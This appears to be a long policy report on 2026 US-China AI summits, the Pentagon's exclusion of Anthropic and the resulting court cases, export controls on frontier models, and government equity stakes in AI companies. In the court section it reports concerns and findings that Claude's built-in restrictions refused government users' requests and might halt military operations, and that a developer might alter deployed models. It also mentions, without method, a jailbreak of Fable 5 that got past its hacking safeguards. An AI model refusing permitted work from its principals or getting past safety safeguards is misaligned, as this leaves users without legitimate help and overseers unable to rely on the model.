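| September: the name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" throughout |
| September: the relationship | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The two countries compete but can cooperate, and should use their own strengths instead of guarding against each other |
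| November: human control | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control |
| November: cooperation | The leaders discussed superintelligence and agreed on minimum guardrails | Trump names "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation, beside farm products and energy |

The agreement on a name seems to have bound the United States more than China. In November, 杨 and 王 still reported Xi as speaking of artificial intelligence, and used the Chinese for "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump. The leaders also did not settle what the new term meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but did not go into a definition. Without a shared definition,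 two governments can hold a dialogue on "SI risks" while one means chatbots and the other means machines that nobody can switch off.

The leaders come closest to agreement on human control, but the US and Chinese accounts describe different commitments. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which limits what armed forces may delegate. Xi's phrase covers all AI, so it could support anything from safety research to tighter supervision of companies. The Xinhua account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

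The leaders also drew opposite conclusions about rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control. Kratsios had been blunter after the September summit, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications. The channel is useful whatever either leader believes about AGI, because today's models can already hack networks. The fact sheet does not define an incident.

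### Leaders who do not see a two-country race

In February 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired an AI summit in Paris. Modi said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their collective future. He spent more time on access for poorer countries, open systems and retraining workers. If Modi meant this, he thinks AGI would change less than Americans expect, and that the most important question is who can use AI.

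Macron was more anxious about falling behind, warning that Europe was not yet in the race and announcing €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France. Like Trump, he thinks a country can lose, but the loss he describes is dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, which a country can escape by having good enough AI of its own, even if it isn't first.

Vance told the same summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final declaration. The British government wanted more in it on global governance and national security, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month.

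CERRE offers a structural explanation for such views. Middle powers, in which it includes Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore, cannot match the two leading powers and must deal with powerful companies that are mostly foreign, so they favour shared international rules and non-binding standards. It considers AI more valuable to them and to the European Union as an input to the whole economy than as a geopolitical goal. A structural realist would expect this, because leaders who cannot win a race have good reason to say that winning is not the goal. Trump and Modi may therefore differ because their countries differ in power, and only differences between leaders in similar positions are good evidence for a domestic filter. The quarrel between Sacks and Helberg is better evidence than the contrast between Trump and Modi, because both men served the same government and faced the same rival.

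### Why speeches are weak evidence

Leaders and officials adapt what they say about AI to their audiences. Trump's talk of a winnable race helps him argue against regulation at home and abroad. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on supply chains for AI. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or build closed, exclusive circles. She may believe this, but a country short of advanced chips would also say it to the countries that control them. Chinese leaders would also have reason to play down an interest in AGI, since declaring a race might bring tighter American controls.

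Summit accounts are selective in the same way. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* compares the statements from May 2026. Chinese officials called Taiwan the most important issue between the countries, but the White House fact sheet omitted it. Each side also attributes motives to the other. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. This explanation would appeal to a domestic audience whether or not it is true.

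Counting words across many documents does not solve the problem. By 2025 more than 60 countries had published AI strategies, and *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* matches the aims in 15 to 20 of these strategies with the instruments meant to achieve them. The most coherent strategies back their aims for economic competitiveness with substantial innovation funding, but aims for ethical AI often lack matching regulation. This method improves on recording which aims appear, because an aim backed by money or law is better evidence of what a government wants. It can still go wrong when vocabulary changes. A program that counted "superintelligence" in American documents would record a surge in September 2026, caused by Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". A program that always translated the Chinese term as AGI would find far more interest in AGI than the writers may have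 intended.

### Budgets, secrecy, staff and chips

Costly decisions are harder to fake than statements. A government that expected AGI to arrive soon and be decisive would probably fund it directly, guard the research closely, hire people to prepare for it, and stop selling its rival the means to build it.

In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Amazon alone put more than ten times as much into AI infrastructure that year. Chinese local governments and state banks provide more, but the sum does not look like a crash programme to build AGI. The American government does not pay for one either. Trump's executive order of November 2025 on the Genesis Mission compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to combine federal laboratories' data and supercomputers with AI to speed up science. Budgets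 are a poor guide to leaders' beliefs about AGI where companies are already spending so much, because an American president who believed AGI was imminent might see no need to add public money.

In 2026 Beijing was still allowing Chinese companies to release powerful models for anyone to download. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that the models will soon decide the balance of power, unless officials think the next generation will matter much more. In early 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, so Beijing seems to guard its experts more closely than the models they build. The American AI Action Plan also encouraged companies to release open models, but Kratsios's memo shows that by 2026 the White House regarded theft from the most advanced laboratories as a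 serious problem.

In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes preparing for AGI. Britain had already gone further in 2023, when it committed £100 million to the body that became its AI Security Institute, which employs specialists to test advanced models. These decisions show that some officials and legislators consider very capable AI likely enough to prepare for. They show less about presidents and prime ministers, because even a leader who doubts that AGI is coming could support a committee as a small precaution.

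Chip exports are more useful evidence because the different beliefs inside the American government lead to opposite choices about them. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the administration eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, in the months before the May summit but kept strict limits on the most advanced ones. Leaders convinced that computing power would settle an imminent contest would hardly have allowed any chip sales to their rival. Washington tightened its restrictions again just before Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new curbs among the strains on the truce.

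The reversal could mean that the officials who fear a decisive Chinese breakthrough had gained influence. It could also be a bargaining move, since the administration was also negotiating over tariffs. Minutes or internal assessments would help distinguish between these explanations, much as the assessments Gorbachev received helped Wohlforth. Until they become public, the pattern of sales and restrictions fits an administration that wants to stay ahead of China but has not decided how close a decisive breakthrough is.

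## How far can Washington compel a private AI company?

The US government has strong powers to stop an AI company from doing something, but weaker and mostly untested powers to make it do something. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and the Commerce Department forced the company to take its two most advanced models offline. By December, Washington still had not gotten Anthropic to supply a model on terms the company had refused. Zakaria's concept of state power covers only what a government can extract for its own purposes, so the power to block a company differs from the power to use its assets.

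### The legal instruments

| Instrument | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Refuse to buy from a company that rejects its conditions | The company can turn down the contract |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | It may not override a company's usual terms of sale |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Keep a company's products out of sensitive government systems | The law requires a specific kind of risk and set procedures |
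| Export controls | Forbid foreigners' access to a technology without a licence | They restrict access without giving the government any use of the technology |
| Seizure | Take over a company and run it | The president normally needs authority from Congress |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. In March 2020, Donald Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients.

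Applying the Act to an AI model is harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are among those terms and that a model without them is a different product. The government could reply that deleting a clause does not make it a different product.

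Seizing an AI company would face a larger legal obstacle. In April 1952, with a steel strike about to begin during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised this, so Truman relied on the president's constitutional powers. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners, and the strike that followed lasted more than seven weeks.

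Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who seized an AI company without a new statute would therefore have a weak case. Under *Youngstown*, Congress could still authorise a takeover, although the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took.

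The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier as a security risk under two laws. Congress passed the first in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks, according to the legal publication Lawfare. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge exclusions under the 2018 law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under the 2011 law start in a district court. The Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic, so two courts judged the same dispute.

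### The demand and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon then gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

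Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for instance, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

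Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the prohibition on surveillance by arguing that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the weapons prohibition on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough when a mistake could be so grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

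On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

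Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other federal agencies. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats imply opposite judgements, because a government excludes a supplier it considers dangerous and compels one it considers essential. They make more sense as bargaining, since Anthropic stood to lose either way.

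Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted that there was no sign yet that the Pentagon had put the announcement into effect.

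Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and said the two sides were "very close". Michael had also written the memorandum justifying the designation, in which he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

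Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies obeyed Trump and cancelled or blocked their use of Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

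### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both courts later reached final decisions and disagreed on almost every point.

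| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2011 | 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract term |
| Did it get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Effect | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor ban | Left the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in place |

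On the speech claim, Lin relied on timing and the government's own words. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security problem. The government's records contain no mention of a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public, when Michael's memorandum cited the company's increasingly hostile conduct in the press. The government argued that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. But it also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so the supposed danger would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the contract.

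The lack of a hearing mattered because the Pentagon had made a factual mistake that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Michael claimed in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The government dropped this claim and argued instead that a future model might contain hard-to-detect flaws.

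The district court found that Anthropic did not fit the 2011 law's definition of a risk. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, as the government conceded, and nothing in the law let him stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, the claim closest to *Youngstown*. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

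Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; Trump had appointed both. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they pointed to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a disagreement between Anthropic and the government over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

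Lin and Katsas were partly assessing different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage a model it had already delivered, while Katsas also considered whether a model might refuse an order because of how the company had trained it. A model can do that even if nobody at Anthropic can access it. There is less evidence that this had happened in military use. The one incident the district court describes in detail involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

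Katsas's reasoning could apply to other companies, since every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive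 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The two rulings don't conflict because they concern different laws. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. It can't force those contractors to drop Anthropic from the rest of their business, and the president's ban on Claude across the civilian government is not in effect.

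### A security decision or a domestic quarrel?

A neoclassical realist can read the dispute in two ways. Hegseth may have been asserting the state's authority over a military supplier because he thought security required it. Or the administration may have let a domestic quarrel deprive the country of one of its best AI models during a war and a contest with China.

The original demand fits the security reading. The January instruction covered all AI suppliers, and Hegseth issued it before threatening Anthropic. A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier that might object during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic suggested officials could call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic said that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military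 decisions.

Security concerns explain the punishment much less well. Ending the contract would have removed Claude from military systems. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, notes that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used law instead of using its ordinary procurement channels. Trump's ban covered agencies with no national security role. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before officials had made the legal findings to support it, and they attacked the company's politics as well as its terms. The formal records do not show that anyone considered a milder measure.

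Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and news reports described the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA starting to use the model, though NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. Lin's injunction had made this use lawful again, so NASA's return does not prove that it had changed its mind. Still, officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have wanted the company's help in securing critical software.

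A government might still give up a good supplier to discourage others from setting conditions. Lin thought that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, an aim that could come from a security motive, resentment or both. If Lin was right, the Pentagon gave up some of what Johansen and Kruck call competence to gain control, which fits the hard regulation they expect in conditions like those of 2026.

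Security concerns explain why the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use and would rather stop buying than accept Anthropic's limits, but a quarrel better explains why the administration tried to damage the company's business elsewhere. How much capability the country lost is unclear, because the injunction limited the ban and the Pentagon has not published any comparison between Claude and its replacements. Internal estimates of that loss from before 27 February would help show which motive drove the decision, since evidence that officials had weighed the loss would suggest they were acting strategically rather than in anger.

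### How rival suppliers strengthened the government

The Pentagon could threaten to exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that those suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the military. Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained.

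If Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model, excluding it would have hurt the Pentagon more, and the Pentagon would have had to negotiate, use the Defense Production Act or seek some form of ownership. Competition among AI companies therefore gave Washington influence that no statute provided. This complicates the idea that a government becomes stronger by concentrating AI development in one national champion, because a company without rivals is harder for the government to replace.

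The companies might have reduced this influence by all refusing the same terms, but they did not act together. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities. In another brief, 38 people who work in the field warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly discussing the dangers of AI.

Rivals help the government only when their products are close substitutes. Officials wanted Anthropic's Mythos, and within weeks of the ban they were discussing how to use it. Anthropic also depended little on the Pentagon. Its military agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company feared losing billions if contractors had to choose between it and the Pentagon. Most of the government's influence therefore came from its threat to Anthropic's other customers, and the district court struck down the broadest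 form of that threat. The exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld still gives contractors some reason to prefer a supplier they can use in all their work.

### Controls on releasing and exporting models

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other officials were deciding how much the government should control access to frontier models. The main federal measures of 2026 differed in who decided on them and whether companies had to obey.

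| Measure | Who decided | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Trump, with the NSA director deciding which models count | Early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities | No |
| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | The Commerce Department issued it | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until the department lifted it |
| Remote-access rule, 15 November | The Treasury and the National Security Council directed it, and the Commerce Department issued it | Advanced chips, and data centres that rent them out | Yes |

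Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* after rejecting an earlier, broader draft that he had planned to sign on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed the signing after calls from David Sacks, by then a former adviser, and other technology figures. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, while some in the industry had wanted 14. The final order set the limit at 30 days.

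The order directs officials to test models' hacking abilities through a classified process. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which that part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

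This sequence fits the social consent prediction that company opposition produces a later and weaker measure than leaders first proposed. The delay was only twelve days, but the final access period was a third as long as the draft's. Sacks's involvement makes it hard to separate company opposition from disagreement among the president's advisers.

Ten days after signing an order that relied on voluntary cooperation, the government used a mandatory power against Anthropic, which received an export control directive on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and announced this the same day. Bloomberg's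 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so officials can apply export controls domestically. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule, as it did to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. Together these powers can come close to a recall of a commercial AI model, since a developer that doesn't know each user's nationality may have to cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now need controls that check users' nationality.

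The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass the safeguards that stop it from helping hackers. The company argued that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law.

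Anthropic had an interest in presenting the problem as small. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that the models returned with new classifiers, programs that screen for risky requests. Anthropic designed the classifiers to close a gap identified in an Amazon report, which suggests the company also thought something needed fixing.

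The episode, sometimes called the Fable 5 precedent, puts the United States at the level of release controls on the scale of state control. The clause in the June order did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials can do under that part of the order and leaves the older export laws intact. The episode also shows that the government can stop a company much faster than it can recruit one. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department within hours, whereas the Pentagon had failed to change two contract clauses after months of negotiation and threats. Foreign customers also lost access, which gave their governments a reason to reconsider depending on American models.

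The rule of 15 November controls computing power rather than models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres using advanced American chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

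The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely credit their own rules to another department, so the wording suggests that the officials responsible for export controls were not the ones who wanted this rule. That fits the division inside the administration over whether to sell China computing power or withhold it.

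## Why did Washington start discussing government stakes in AI companies in 2026?

Washington started discussing stakes in AI companies because the technology had become unpopular while its owners looked likely to become extremely rich. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies, OpenAI offered the government a 5 per cent stake, and President Trump liked the idea of making Americans partners in the industry. The administration had already bought stakes in dozens of other companies, mostly to secure supplies of chips and minerals, a reason that doesn't apply well to OpenAI. By early December 2026, neither the government nor any frontier AI company had announced a stake.

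### What a shareholding gives the government

A shareholder may receive income, information and a vote. Command, the power to tell managers what to do, normally requires a majority of the votes. How much of each a government gets depends on the size of its stake and the terms of the deal. The first two arrangements in the table already exist.

| Arrangement | Income | Information | Vote | Command |
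|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake (Intel, 9.9 per cent) | Any dividends, and any gain if the government sells | No special access | Votes with the board on most matters | None |
| "Golden share" (U.S. Steel) | None from the share itself | Depends on the agreement | Veto over plant closures and certain other decisions | Can block, but not direct |
| Half-ownership (Sanders's bill) | Half of any dividends | Through a public commission | Half the votes | Can block decisions and press for others |
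| Full nationalisation | All profits and losses | Everything the company knows | No other shareholders | Complete |

U.S. Steel gave the government a golden share to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. Within months, Trump used the share when the company announced a pause in production at its Granite City plant in Illinois, even though it planned to keep paying the workers, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A share with almost no financial value thus gave the government more control than owning a tenth of Intel did. *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026) points out that the Pentagon has since acquired a stake in tungsten that also looks like a golden share.

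Washington can also obtain income or control without owning anything. It takes a cut of chipmakers' earnings from sales to China in exchange for export licences. *National Security and the New Command Economy* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026) describes this as one of several departures from the traditional American market system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, though it held no shares in the company. A small passive stake in an AI company would therefore bring the government money but little new power.

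### From Intel to forty companies

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to acquire 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for about $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. Much of the money came from grants that the government had promised but not yet paid to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising American chip factories. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*).

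The government gave up some control to get its Intel shares. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that it has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information. It also dropped its rights to reclaim money or share profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant. Intel therefore moved up the scale of state control, from subsidy to part-ownership, even as the conditions on its government funding became looser.

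The deal's formal terms leave out some of the government's influence. Shortly before Intel agreed to the deal, Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to lose his job. Afterwards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to encourage them to buy from Intel. Sebastian Mallaby described Lutnick's calls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, citing the New York Times.

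Other deals followed. Early in the year, the Cato Institute (2026) counted permanent, direct stakes in 12 private firms. By July, CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion across the Commerce, Defense and Energy Departments and the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad. The total reached 34 on 2 October and 40 on 23 October, as DeHaven (2026) reported in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*. Cato's count used a narrower definition, and Roytburg notes that some of the announced deals, including nine with quantum computing firms, were closer to outline terms than signed agreements. The portfolio has certainly grown, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

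International pressure explains many of these purchases. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and weapons, in April and October 2025. The US government then invested more in critical minerals, which accounted for nine of the first sixteen deals that CFR recorded. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes the stakes as a way to depend less on China and bring critical manufacturing home. Neoclassical realists expect this sequence, in which a rival exposes a weakness and the government responds with the instruments it already has.

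The legal basis for these stakes is thin. Of the four agencies, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own shares, under a 2018 law meant for development projects abroad. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel deal argue that the government needs Congress's permission to become part-owner of a listed company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would give that permission by creating a framework for federal shareholdings, and it would cover existing ones retroactively.

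The government also has no plan for selling its current stakes, and no supervisor for them comparable to the one Congress created the last time it bought into companies on a large scale. In October 2008 Congress set up a $700 billion rescue fund and, in the same law, a special inspector general to oversee the money. The government used the fund to buy stakes in banks and car companies, and sold its last General Motors shares in about 2013.

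Even so, the policy may outlast Trump. A Cato Institute article (2026) called Republican opposition "muted" and warned that this would make criticism of Sanders's plan unconvincing. DeHaven quotes Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser to President Biden, who wants to "institutionalize industrial policy" and thinks it will last.

### Sanders's half and OpenAI's twentieth

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching public ownership to the administration since 2025, and OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper in April 2026. The idea attracted wide attention in early June, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of the biggest AI companies into public ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates must benefit humanity.

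Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in stock. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress. Sanders thus wants the public to have control over AI companies as well as income from them, and hopes it could use that control to slow AI down.

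Trump wants something much milder. On 5 June the president told reporters that a government stake could be "a beautiful thing" and would make Americans partners in the AI revolution. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that supporters in the industry had discussed shares of 1 to 5 per cent. Trump said the administration was talking to AI companies about a stake, which surprised some of them, according to four people who spoke to the Washington Examiner for *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance later said Trump preferred "pre-distribution", meaning giving people assets in advance, to handing out cash.

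The administration had not decided who would hold the shares. Semafor reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's. Trump promised to gather 12 to 15 executives to discuss the idea. A week after his remarks, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which made any such meeting more awkward.

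On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's most recent funding round. OpenAI wanted the other leading developers to give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware found no indication that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about when the company could release its models.

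Anthropic supports sharing AI's gains but has not offered any of its own stock. Its June policy framework backed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI, and mentioned sovereign wealth funds. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that in early July the company and the White House both denied having discussed a government stake. At that time 5 per cent of Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion, more than the same share of OpenAI.

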